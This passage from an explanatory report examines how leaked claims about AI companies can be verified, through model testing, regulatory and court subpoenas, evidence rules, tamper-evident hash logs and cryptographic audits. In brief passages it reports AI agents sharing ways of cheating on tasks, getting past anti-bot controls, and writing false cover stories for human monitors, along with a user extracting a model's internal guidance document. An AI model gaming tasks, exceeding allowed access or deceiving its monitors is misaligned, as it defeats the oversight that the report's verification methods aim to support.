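The five people's least certain claim is about motive. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security, while OpenAI says it invests heavily in protecting itself. Managers' budgets and their replies to particular warnings would be better evidence of their priorities than what either side says. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August, which suggests the company took the problem seriously by then.

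### A denial that turned out to be wrong

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times about a test that Microsoft had run in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that the new version of Bing being tested contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had also heard that Microsoft went ahead without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. The story, reprinted in the NZ Herald, includes a denial from Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw, who said the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

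Kokotajlo's account was second-hand and Shaw's denial was specific, so it was reasonable at the time to doubt the claim. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* mentioned the denial and warned readers not to expect startling allegations. But Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

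It is unclear when Microsoft changed its position. Madhyamam places the confirmation after an investigation that The New Yorker published in April 2026. Yet a copy of the original New York Times story, posted on The Lowdown Blog (2024), already has the words "initially denied", which suggests that Microsoft had corrected itself much earlier. The case doesn't show whether Shaw knew the denial was false. A spokesman can repeat wrong information from colleagues, so the reliability of even a specific denial depends on the records behind it.

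On 23 November 2022, before Kokotajlo spoke, a user in India posted on Microsoft's public support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told them "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but noted that they resembled replies other Bing users received months later. The post supports the claim that Microsoft was testing a strange chatbot in India. It provides almost no evidence about whether that chatbot used GPT-4, particularly since, according to Semafor, Microsoft told reporters in February 2023 that its Indian tests used "earlier models".

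Later accounts shouldn't each be counted as independent confirmation, because some of the same people may have spoken to several of the reporters. AIWI lists a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who conducted more than 250 interviews and also reported a test without safety approval. The New Yorker's reporters conducted more than 100 interviews and had internal documents. Microsoft's confirmation is stronger evidence than another retelling because Microsoft ran the test.

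The confirmation, as Madhyamam describes it, covers the use of GPT-4 but not the missing approval. It is also unclear what OpenAI knew. Madhyamam's summary includes a report that OpenAI advised against the test and a statement that its leaders did not hear about it at the time. These could both be true if the advice came from less senior staff. The board's minutes and the messages between the companies would show who knew what.

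### Repeating a result on a released model

Outsiders can sometimes test the model themselves instead of deciding whether to trust a source. In late November 2025, a user named Richard Weiss noticed that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked about its instructions, kept producing passages from what looked like an internal Anthropic document about Claude's character and values. Weiss asked for the text repeatedly, then ran many copies of the model and kept the wording that most of them returned. The result was a long, coherent document.

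Other people with access to the model could try the same thing, so they didn't have to believe Weiss. But repetition alone would not have been enough, because with the same prompt and the least random settings, a model can produce nearly the same text each time even if it is making the text up. It is more convincing if different prompts, starting at different points in the document, produce the same wording. A model that has memorised the document would often reproduce that wording, while one that was inventing it would probably contradict itself.

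The experiment could show that the text was stored in the model, but not who wrote it or how Anthropic had used it. Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, then confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it. She added that such extractions were not always completely accurate. Anthropic published a newer version in January 2026, which outsiders could compare with the extracted text.

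Outsiders can check a leaked test result this way if they can use the same version of the model, know how the company did the test and can run enough trials. Suppose that, according to a leaked report, the model gave usable help with a certain cyberattack in 40% of attempts. If the rate is still 40%, the chance that 20 independent attempts all fail is about 1 in 27,000 (0.6 to the 20th power). Twenty failures would therefore be very strong evidence that the released model doesn't behave as the report describes.

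If outsiders test the model and don't get the report's figure of about 40%, that would not show that the report was forged, because the company may have retrained the model after the test or added a filter that blocks the test's requests. If they do get about 40%, they have confirmed the danger but not the report's authenticity, since a forger could have run the same test on the public model and put the correct figure in a fake report. This would matter if the report were supposed to prove that managers knew about the danger before release.

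Most reporters and members of the public can't test claims about an unreleased model because they don't have access to it. Anthropic's early customers could have tested some of the claims in the Mythos drafts, and a company may invite evaluators such as METR. Released models can also become unavailable later. OpenAI has already taken o3 out of production, so someone checking an old claim about it may no longer be able to use the same system.

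Past incidents are even harder to corroborate, because what a model did depended on its permissions, software and tasks that day. Nobody outside Microsoft can now query the version of Bing that ran in India in 2022 to ask which model it used. Even if a company provided the same model, failing to make it escape a new test environment would not show that it had never escaped an old one.

Some incidents leave traces on other people's computers, where outsiders can find them. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI, outside researchers and Australia's prime minister revealed more than 15 incidents involving the company's agents in the two months after it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators found that agents had taken over a mostly abandoned German wiki and used it to share ways of cheating on tasks.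 The research group Transluce found that other agents had got past an Australian health agency's anti-bot controls.

OpenAI missed some of this activity for months, and its staff were still finding new cases in internal logs. Outside traces can therefore reveal things that even the company doesn't know, but a private test leaves no such traces if the model never reaches anyone else's system.

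## How can regulators and courts test an insider's claim?

Some public authorities can order an AI company to hand over its internal records, which a reporter can only request. Officials can therefore use a leaked file to work out what to ask for, then rely on the company's own copy instead of the leak once the company produces it.

The day after Reuters reported on Meta's leaked chatbot rules in August 2025, Senator Josh Hawley responded with a letter asking Meta for every draft and final version of the rules and the names of the people responsible for changing them. Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee, and Senate committees, unlike reporters, can issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce records or testify.

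### Following one tip

Suppose an engineer at a Californian company tells the state's attorney general that in March a model gave usable help with a cyberattack in 40% of trials. The company's public report on the model mentions only a later test, in which the rate was 5%. The engineer attaches one page of the March report, retyped to remove any hidden marks.

Anyone could have typed a page supplied by an insider. But California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so if the page suggests that a developer did this, the attorney general has a possible violation to investigate. A more general state law lets the attorney general demand records and question witnesses under oath.

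An official first records when the page arrived and asks the engineer where the original is. A folder name or test run number would be more useful at this stage than proof of who wrote the report, because the company would find it harder to overlook the original.

The attorney general's office next writes to the company, telling it to keep all its records about testing the model and to switch off automatic deletion. If officials fear that the company will destroy records anyway, they can ask a court for a preservation order. These orders can be very broad. In May 2025, a judge in The New York Times' copyright case told OpenAI to keep ChatGPT's output, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this harmed its users' privacy, and the duty to keep new data ended that September.

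Officials then demand the documents. If they asked for the March report by its title, the company would know someone had leaked it and could check who had opened it, as the NSA did with Reality Winner's report. Asking for every evaluation of the model between January and June is safer. The company then can't tell which reports the officials already know about, so leaving one out is risky. The wider request also covers any later tests the engineer failed to mention.

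The investigators also interview all 12 members of the testing team, one at a time and under oath. They ask each person how the team ran the test and who decided to leave the result out. The engineer answers the same questions as everyone else, so the interview itself doesn't reveal who the source is. A confidentiality agreement doesn't normally excuse a witness from answering a subpoena, so a subpoena may help colleagues who were willing to talk but afraid to volunteer.

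Finally, the investigators compare the wording and figures in the copies, since the retyped page can't have the same hash as the original. Morgan Lewis' *AI-Driven Fake Evidence* (2025), a law firm's guide for litigators, recommends looking for copies held by other people and asking for a file in its original format if the other side provides only a PDF. If the company's copy gives the rate as 14% instead of 40%, a third copy in an outside laboratory's mailbox could show which figure someone changed.

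The company might instead reply that no such report exists. This denial should reassure officials more when lying to them is riskier. Say officials start with odds of 2 to 9 that the tip is true, or about 18%, and that an innocent company would always deny having the report. If a guilty company would falsely deny it 30% of the time, the denial lowers the probability to about 6%. If the penalties are so small that a guilty company would lie 90% of the time, the probability falls only to about 17%.

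### Who can demand an AI company's records?

The European Commission has the clearest powers. It has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). *Article 91* of the AI Act (European Commission, online text) lets it demand the technical documentation the act requires and any other information it needs to assess whether a provider is complying.

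The request must specify what information the Commission wants, set a deadline and warn of fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". A company that supplied a favourable test but withheld an unfavourable one covered by the request could therefore be fined for giving incomplete information, even if every figure it supplied were correct. Lawyers can answer on the company's behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they provide.

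If the documents are not enough, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, and lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Officials who had received the engineer's tip could therefore repeat the cyberattack test, but they would need the version that the team tested in March.

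The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that companies can also face fines for not responding at all.

Neither article lets officials question employees under oath or search an office. The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. A company could argue that this exemption stops the Commission from investigating models the company has tested but never released, and some of the most worrying leaks concern such models.

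California's attorney general has to rely on general powers to investigate suspected violations of SB 53, because the law doesn't create an inspector who can enter a company and test its models. A large developer that makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue.

American federal agencies can also demand records, but none has a power designed for advanced AI. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to provide documents and testimony if it suspects that they deceived consumers. It can also order them to answer questions for a study, as it did in September 2025 when it asked seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, how they test chatbots for harm to children. Prosecutors can obtain subpoenas through a grand jury if they suspect a federal crime, and congressional committees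 can issue their own.

| Authority | What it can demand | Can it question people under oath? | Main penalties for a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents, information and access to models | Not under Articles 91 and 92 | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| California attorney general | Records relevant to a suspected violation | Yes | Prosecution for lying under oath |
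| FTC | Records and answers about possible deception, or for a study | Yes | Up to five years in prison for a deliberate lie |
| Congressional committees | Records relevant to a subject Congress could legislate on | Yes | Up to five years in prison for a deliberate lie |

Deliberately lying to a federal investigator can bring up to five years in prison, even if the speaker is not under oath. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can bring up to 20 years. But prosecutors have to prove intent, so an employee who misremembers a test has not committed a crime.

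Concealing a dangerous test result isn't in itself a federal crime, so an American agency needs another reason to investigate, such as a false claim to customers or investors. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a House discussion draft from June 2026 that has not become law, would only partly change this. Licensed outside organisations would audit developers, and a federal centre would analyse their reports. The centre's other information would be "publicly available or voluntarily provided", so it would depend on the auditors to find anything a company wanted to hide.

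Many other countries have no authority that can compel an AI developer to reveal its safety tests. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute has examined many leading models, but by agreement with the companies. If a British insider reported a hidden result to the institute, its staff could ask to see the original, but the company could refuse.

### What came out in Musk v. OpenAI

Private lawsuits can also force companies to disclose records. In American civil cases, a process called discovery requires each side to hand over relevant documents that the other side requests, including damaging ones. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company in 2024, arguing that it had betrayed its nonprofit mission. The case revealed records that no reporter had obtained.

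The evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI included private notes by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In 2017, while the founders were discussing whether to create a for-profit company, Brockman wrote that if they did so three months after telling Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, "it was a lie". In January 2026, the judge cited the notes in deciding that a jury should hear the case. OpenAI published longer extracts and said Musk's lawyers had quoted the notes selectively, but it did not call them forged. If an anonymous source had leaked the same words, people might have spent weeks arguing about whether Brockman wrote them.

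Testimony under oath also showed that much of a well-known, authentic memo was second-hand. In October 2025, Musk's lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, about a 52-page memo he had written for the board in 2023. It accused the chief executive, Sam Altman, of a pattern of lying. Sutskever had sent it as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak, but a copy survived. He testified that most of the screenshots in it came from one colleague, Mira Murati, and that he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved.

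Discovery is a poor tool for most insiders because it requires someone with grounds to sue and enough money to continue for years. It also covers only the subject of the lawsuit. If one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 sued, discovery could produce records such as Jasmine Wang's request to the IT department. But many American employment contracts require private arbitration, where the public may never see the records.

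### How American courts authenticate a file

A company's own copy of a document usually meets the low threshold for authentication under Federal Rule of Evidence 901. When a company produces a document from its files, many courts treat that as good evidence that the document is authentic, so a leaked memo becomes much easier to use once the company has handed over the same text.

Two rules added in 2017 let a qualified person authenticate electronic evidence with a signed certificate instead of appearing in court. Rule 902(13) covers records that a computer system generates, such as a log of who opened a file. The person must certify that the system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. A technician typically hashes the original drive and the copy, then certifies that the hashes match. In both cases the other side must get notice and a chance to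 object.

Matching hashes don't show that a report on the drive was genuine in the first place. Anonymous sources can't use these rules themselves, because someone has to sign the certificate, but an investigator who copies the company's server can use them.

Even if a document is authentic, jurors may not get to see it. Courts generally exclude out-of-court statements offered to prove that their contents are true. However, when someone sues or prosecutes a company, an employee's statement about their own work counts as the company's own, so the other side can use it. An engineer's email about a test they ran would normally qualify, but an email repeating a rumour about another team might not.

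The low threshold leaves courts vulnerable to good forgeries. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in a California state court, the plaintiffs submitted a video that seemed to show a witness testifying. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the voice was monotone, the face was blurred and the expressions repeated every few seconds. She could also compare the video with another, authentic exhibit in which the same woman appeared. Kolakowski concluded that the video was a deepfake and dismissed the case in September 2025. The plaintiffs argued that she had suspected AI without proving it, but she refused to reconsider.

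Kolakowski caught a fake through flaws that newer software tends to avoid. A case in Texas is more worrying. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an informant gave the federal government fabricated audiovisual material convincing enough to get someone indicted. Prosecutors later dropped the case without giving a public reason, and the fabrication came out in court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established whether the informant used AI.

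### Should a suspected deepfake face a higher standard?

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted a new Rule 901(c) for evidence that one side calls an AI fabrication. The objecting side must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone used generative AI to fabricate all or part of the item. If it succeeds, the side offering the item must convince the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

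Today a judge who thinks a leaked recording is 40% likely to be genuine can still let the jury hear it if a reasonable jury could decide it was real. Under the draft, that judge would have to exclude the recording once the company had made its initial showing. According to the draft's explanatory note, testimony from a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily be enough at the second step, because a good fake can fool the witness too.

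The strongest reason for the change is that the old threshold dates from a time when forgery took skill. Brinsa reports that at the committee's meeting on 15 October 2026, OpenAI's policy counsel, Shira Anderson, said she did not believe there would be a scientific way to detect AI images in the future. A product director from Meta said people could not distinguish the newest fakes from authentic media. Both speakers work on systems for labelling AI content, so they may favour labels over detection, but their warning is consistent with the poor results of many independent tests.

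The main argument against stricter evidence rules is that courts have seen few disputes over deepfakes. In early 2026, the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed federal judges. Of the 931 who responded, only 15 had dealt with a claim that a photograph, video or recording was a deepfake, and most of those had seen just one. Starling Lab (2026), which studies digital evidence, reports that only five of the 15 thought changes to the rules should be considered. According to the same report, the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn thinks courts shouldn't raise the threshold for admitting evidence, partly because lawyers can already challenge an item's origin and chain of custody.

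The survey is weaker evidence about how many fakes reach court, because nobody challenges a fake that everyone believes. The committee learned of the Texas case only because a judge mentioned it in a survey response. But the survey gives little reason to fear that unsupported objections succeed. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* concludes from it that merely calling evidence a "deepfake" would not help a litigant in most federal courtrooms. The first step of the draft would therefore mostly formalize what judges already do.

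The draft could unintentionally disadvantage AI insiders. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of eight facts that could support a claim of fabrication (summarised by Brinsa). They include missing metadata, the absence of the original file and gaps in the chain of custody. A careful source creates all three deliberately, by removing metadata, sharing a retyped copy and refusing to name colleagues. A company could cite these precautions as signs of forgery, and the insider might then have to reveal much more to satisfy the judge. The list would be fairer with an instruction that judges also consider whether the source had an innocent reason for each gap.

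In May 2026 the committee decided the change was not yet warranted, but kept working on the text so it could act quickly if deepfakes became common. That seems a reasonable compromise, although new federal rules take years to come into force even when the wording is ready. By autumn, judiciary officials were "inching toward mothballing" their AI rules project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

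### When the evidence is an AI's verdict

Proposed Rule 707 deals with evidence that everyone agrees came from AI. Suppose a company runs a leaked recording through a voice detector, which scores it as 95% likely to be fake. If an expert presented that score, Rule 702 would require the company to show that the method was reliable and that the expert had applied it properly. It isn't clear that the same requirement applies if an employee prints the score and hands it to the court, but Rule 707 would apply it there too.

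This would help protect insiders, since some detectors do little better than guessing on the newest fakes. A revised draft from May 2026 would ordinarily require the company to provide an expert to explain the system. In exceptional circumstances, the company could rely on other proof, such as independent tests showing a low error rate. It would also have to notify the other side.

The proposal has divided lawyers. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, rejected the complaint that the rule would encourage this practice because "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

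The US Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered machine-generated evidence, and cast the only vote against publishing the proposal in 2025. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* also describes an objection from the American Association for Justice, a lawyers' group, that the original wording could cover routine evidence such as location data and security-camera footage. The revised draft partly addresses this objection by covering "artificial intelligence" instead of anything "machine-generated".

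The cost of expert analysis is harder to fix. Digital forensic experts charge from a few hundred dollars for hourly advice to several thousand dollars per project, and more in prominent cases, according to NAPCO's *The End of Reality* (2025). A large AI company could easily afford this, but the expense might stop a dismissed engineer from using a detector's result to show that a recording is genuine.

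In May, the committee did not send the revised rule out for further comment, and in June its supervising body agreed to more study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

### The English presumption of authenticity

In English civil courts, a party that receives a document from its opponent is treated as accepting that it is authentic unless the party serves a notice requiring proof. Rule 32.19 of the Civil Procedure Rules sets the deadline for this notice as the deadline for witness statements or seven days after the party receives the document, whichever is later. Once the notice is served, the opponent has to provide credible evidence that the document is authentic, such as testimony from its author.

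This presumption would help an insider who had a few genuine documents, because the company would have to challenge each one openly or accept it. It is more dangerous when the company supplies the documents. Hopkins and Carvalho (2026), in *Authenticity of disclosed documents and AI*, point out that a dishonest party could bury a forgery among hundreds of thousands of files, where the other side might not notice it until too late. They still think few lawyers would want to abolish the presumption, since proving every document would be far too expensive. They suggest that parties might eventually have to certify whether they used AI to create or edit documents they disclose. A forger could lie on the certificate too, but would then risk punishment for contempt of court.

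A determined opponent can still expose forgeries under the English system. In *Crypto Open Patent Alliance v Wright* (2024), the High Court rejected the computer scientist Craig Wright's claim to have invented Bitcoin and found that he had forged documents on a large scale. Experts had found fonts and traces of software newer than the dates on the documents, but exposing the forgeries took a well-funded opponent and a long trial.

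### False tips, secrecy and missing records

Compulsory powers are useful only if officials pick the right tips to investigate. AI makes it easy to send an authority thousands of detailed false reports, and a company might do so to burden a competitor with document demands.

Imagine an office with three investigators who each work 220 days a year. If a proper first review takes two days, they can review 330 tips a year. If 2,000 arrive and only 20 are true, choosing at random would find about three of the true ones. Suppose they first spend half an hour checking each tip for a private detail that matches the company's confidential filings, such as the name of an unreleased model. If 80% of true tips and 10% of false ones pass, 214 tips remain, including 16 true ones, and the team has time to review them all. The four true tips it rejected might come from honest people who carefully left out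 such details, so the team should tell rejected tipsters what was missing if it can.

Even a successful investigation may not inform the public. Officials who obtain trade secrets normally have to keep them confidential, judges can seal court records, and grand juries work in secret. SB 53 also exempts companies' incident reports from California's public records law. A regulator could therefore confirm that the engineer's 40% figure was genuine, agree on a remedy with the company and publish only a short statement. Readers would have to trust the regulator's judgement, though they could compare the statement with the company's earlier denials.

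Companies can also withhold confidential communications with their lawyers about legal advice. If managers sent the March result to a lawyer and asked whether they had to report it, investigators might never see that exchange. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege protects communications but not the facts in them, so the engineers would still have to answer questions about how often the model had succeeded. But a company can delay an investigation for months by claiming privilege over thousands of documents and leaving a judge to decide which claims are valid.

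Some records will no longer exist. When the game company Epic sued Google over its app store, Google had a duty to keep relevant messages but let employees use chats that disappeared after 24 hours. The judge found in 2023 that Google had failed in that duty and told jurors they could assume the missing chats would have hurt its case. Under the federal rules, a judge can normally give that instruction only if the company intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. If the imaginary AI company routinely deleted its test logs every 30 days and the engineer came forward in June, officials might find no logs from March and be unable to show that anyone had broken a rule.

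## Could AI companies keep records that settle later disputes?

If the engineer's retyped page shows 40% and the company's copy shows 14%, officials may have no third copy to compare them with. A company could prevent such disputes by giving an outsider a hash of each test report as soon as staff finish it. Anyone who later obtained a copy of the report could check it against that hash.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly suggests that data centres could routinely produce verifiable records of their work, which would let outsiders later check claims about particular incidents, such as a model's attempt to game its safety tests. That proposal depends on security hardware that is still in development, but a log of ordinary test reports needs only software.

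### A log with four reports

Suppose a company's staff finish four evaluation reports on 10 March. The company could log them like this:

1. A program hashes each report, which gives H1, H2, H3 and H4.
2. The program joins H1 to H2 and hashes the result to get H12. It does the same with H3 and H4 to get H34.
3. It joins H12 to H34 and hashes the result. This last hash is the root.
4. The company publishes the root that evening or deposits it with a regulator.
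5. The company attaches to each report the hashes that a reader would need to check it against the root.

This structure, called a Merkle tree, also lets an insider timestamp a whole folder at once. Changing a single character in any report would change the root.

Suppose an insider leaks report three, which contains the 40% figure. The insider needs the exact file and two hashes, H4 and H12. A reporter hashes the file to get H3, joins H3 to H4 to get H34, joins H12 to H34, and checks that the result matches the root from 10 March. The other three reports stay secret. For a log of a million reports, the insider would need only 20 hashes. Step 5 protects the source, because an employee who had to request H4 and H12 from a server would leave a record.

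The company can use the same log against a forger:

| Goal | What to reveal | What anyone can then check |
|---|---|---|
| An insider proves that report three is genuine | Report three, H4 and H12 | The file leads to the root |
| The company shows that someone altered report three | H3, H4 and H12 | H3 leads to the root, but the altered file has a different hash |
| The company shows that it never logged an invented report | H1, H2, H3 and H4 | The four hashes lead to the root, and the invented file matches none of them |

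The company could refute either forgery without publishing any of the reports. David Satter, by contrast, had to share his original before anyone could show what the hackers had changed. Even for a log of 5,000 reports, the company would need to publish only about 320 kilobytes of hashes.

If staff finish a fifth report the next day, the program joins the old root to H5 and hashes them to get a new root. Anyone who saved the old root can repeat the calculation and confirm that the first four reports are still in the log, unchanged. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends this kind of log for AI systems that assess grant applications. The log would also help when a company routinely deletes files. If the company deleted report three after 30 days, an insider's copy would still match the root, and the company could not produce a milder version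 that matched.

### Copies that no longer match

A source who retypes a report or deletes its metadata changes its hash, so the copy no longer matches the log. If an employer sent each person a slightly different copy, at most one could match the log.

The company could allow for this by using a program to remove the formatting and extra spaces from each report, then hashing the plain text. A source could then retype a page and still match the log, unless the company had also varied the wording. Hashing each line separately would let the source prove that a report contained a particular line while keeping the rest private. If report three had 32 lines, the source would need to supply five more hashes to prove that it contained the line with the 40% figure.

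However, short lines are easy to guess. A competitor who knew the wording but not the percentage could hash all 101 versions from 0% to 100% and see which one matched. The usual solution is to add a long random number to each line before hashing it. The source would also need that number, so the company would have to store it with the report.

### Who should hold the log?

If the company kept the roots to itself, it could replace report three after a scandal and rebuild the whole log to match. Depositing each root with an outsider prevents this. It also prevents backdating, because a report written in June won't match a root deposited in March. By contrast, a company that runs its own mail server can backdate a signed email.

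A dishonest company might still give one root to a regulator and another to its auditor, so the people who hold the roots need to compare them. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes that tamper-evident logs are older than today's AI systems, but its prototype, which records the policy decisions of AI systems, has no independent witnesses to compare roots.

The choice of holder also determines who can authenticate a leak. If the roots are public and every report comes with its hashes, anyone can authenticate one, including a hacker who wants to prove to a buyer that stolen files are genuine. If only a regulator holds the hashes, the public has to take the regulator's word. Companies would probably prefer this second arrangement, which would work for an engineer who reports to California's attorney general but not for someone who goes to the press because the authorities did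 nothing.

### The test that nobody logged

A matching hash proves that the company logged report three by 10 March, but not that the 40% figure is true. Leaving a result out is even easier than falsifying it. If a manager tells the team not to file the 40% result, the log contains three reports and looks normal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the same weakness in the logs of AI agents. Recomputing the hashes shows that nobody has altered or removed a record, but it doesn't reveal actions that were never logged, because they leave no gap.

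One remedy is to log each test before anyone knows the result. The testing software could record the model's version, the name of the test and the time as soon as a run begins. An entry with no result would show investigators which run to ask about. Staff could still avoid the log by running the test with other software.

Another remedy is to account for all the computing a data centre does. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that if a data centre's records cover nearly all of its significant work, they can support the claim that no significant work went unrecorded. This method seems much better suited to training than to testing. At 200 tokens (word fragments) a second, one chip could generate 1,000-token answers to 500 prompts in about 42 minutes. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours a day, so nobody would notice the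 missing time. A test of a larger model might use a few dozen chips and still be easy to hide.

Staff may also stop writing things down, or use messages that disappear, as Ilya Sutskever and Google's employees did. If a company logged every message permanently, more of its sensitive discussions would probably move to phone calls. Logging test results and formal decisions, but not ordinary conversation, would be wiser. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists records an auditor might examine, including raw logs from attempts to make a model misbehave, the results of dangerous-capability tests, and unredacted board minutes. Software can log the test records automatically, but directors who know their minutes are permanent may say less in meetings.

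AI agents' work is easier to document because software can record it as it happens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to record an agent's inputs, tool use and reasoning, and advises organisations that deploy agents to protect those logs from tampering. The record of an agent's actions should be more reliable than the record of its reasoning, since some unreleased models have reportedly written false cover stories for human monitors.

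### Signed models and sealed tests

Even when nobody disputes a report, people may still disagree about which version of the model the team tested. A company can establish the version by signing the model's weights file and putting that file's hash in the report. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (April 2025) announced free software that can sign models of any size and format. The software records each signature in a public append-only log, according to PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, though a company might want a private log for models it has not announced. Google (2025) cautions that the guarantee depends on the training system being trustworthy, since a signature can't reveal tampering that happened before someone signed the file.

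Test reports are further behind. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) describes a standard format for testing AI agents, but the reports it produces are still unsigned files that anyone handling them could edit. Its developers plan to add signatures.

A signed report still requires trusting the company about the score. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses hardware to certify the score instead. The company sends its encrypted model, and an auditor sends an encrypted test, to a sealed part of a processor that the machine's owner can't look into. The sealed part runs the test, and the hardware signs a statement linking the score to hashes of the model and the test. The statement then goes into a log.

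An insider who leaked such a statement would have evidence that the model got that score, which a matching hash can't provide. The statement would not show that the test was good or that the score reflected the model's full ability.

The prototype was small and slow. Schnabl and colleagues ran three tests of 500 prompts each on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), which they had compressed to fit. The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost of running the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, so a test that required 10 million tokens would take about 63 days, compared with 14 hours on the graphics chip. Compression also hurt the model's performance, lowering its accuracy on one test from 58.9% to 51.4%.

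Schnabl and colleagues expect that newer graphics chips with a sealed mode could reduce the extra cost to about five times. Everyone would still have to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have found several ways to attack sealed processors.

### Proving a score without showing the model

A company can also prove a score mathematically, without a trusted chip. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a method in which the company first commits to the model's weights. The auditor then chooses some texts, and the company computes the model's score on them and makes a zero-knowledge proof that the score is correct, without showing the auditor the weights. Because the company commits before it sees the texts, it can't tune the model to them or substitute a safer one.

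This could help the officials investigating the engineer's tip, who need to test the model as it was in March. If the company had committed to that version and kept the weights, the officials could test it a year later without taking possession of it.

Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and that an auditor could check it in under half a second. Committing to the weights takes about another half hour, but the company does this only once. The estimate adds up separately measured parts of the calculation, so a complete proof could take longer. The score measures how well the model predicts a given text, and the auditor can choose texts in which a model refuses a harmful request. But the estimate covers only 512 tokens of text, and a realistic attempt at a cyberattack would involve a much longer exchange.

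### Proofs about training

Insiders also make claims about training, such as that a company trained its model on the answers to a public test. Proving every step of training in zero knowledge is far too slow. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system, Kaizen, that needed 882 seconds per step for a model with about 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 100,000 training steps would take 2.8 years, even for a model that small.

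*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) uses a signed transcript of training. For each training step, the software adds an entry containing fingerprints of the data and of the model before and after the step. It also repeats a random 1% of the steps to check that they produce the recorded result. If a company cheated in a single step, the software would have only a 1% chance of repeating that step, but if it cheated in 500, the chance of repeating at least one would be over 99%.

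The largest model that Liu and Sharma tested had 2.02 billion parameters. Recording its training added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to memory use. Their method also detects undeclared data, which a 2023 method called proof-of-training-data often missed. The earlier method relied on signs that a model had briefly memorised the data it had supposedly just been trained on.

But an outsider needs the finished model to check a transcript, and also the training data to run every check. A regulator might get both, but people who can only chat with the model couldn't check anything. The fast version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the company's own computers. Liu and Sharma assume the company can't tamper with this program, which is a strong assumption if the company has skilled engineers and a reason to cheat.

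Chips could make the record harder to fake by saving hashes of a model's weights during training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that this was one to five years away, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says such methods still need research and development.

| Method | What it could settle | Largest model tested | Extra cost |
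|---|---|---|---|
| Signed model file | Which version a team tested | The software accepts any size | One signature per version |
| Test in sealed hardware (Schnabl and colleagues) | What score a model got | 8 billion parameters | About 48 times the price per token |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a score (Liang and colleagues) | How a committed model does on texts chosen later | 13 billion parameters, estimated from parts | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |
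| Signed training transcript (Liu and Sharma) | What data went into a model | 2.02 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time |

The leading companies rarely reveal the size of their models, but the newest are almost certainly much larger than any of these. Hashing reports costs almost nothing however large the model is, so a company could start with that.

### What companies have to keep now

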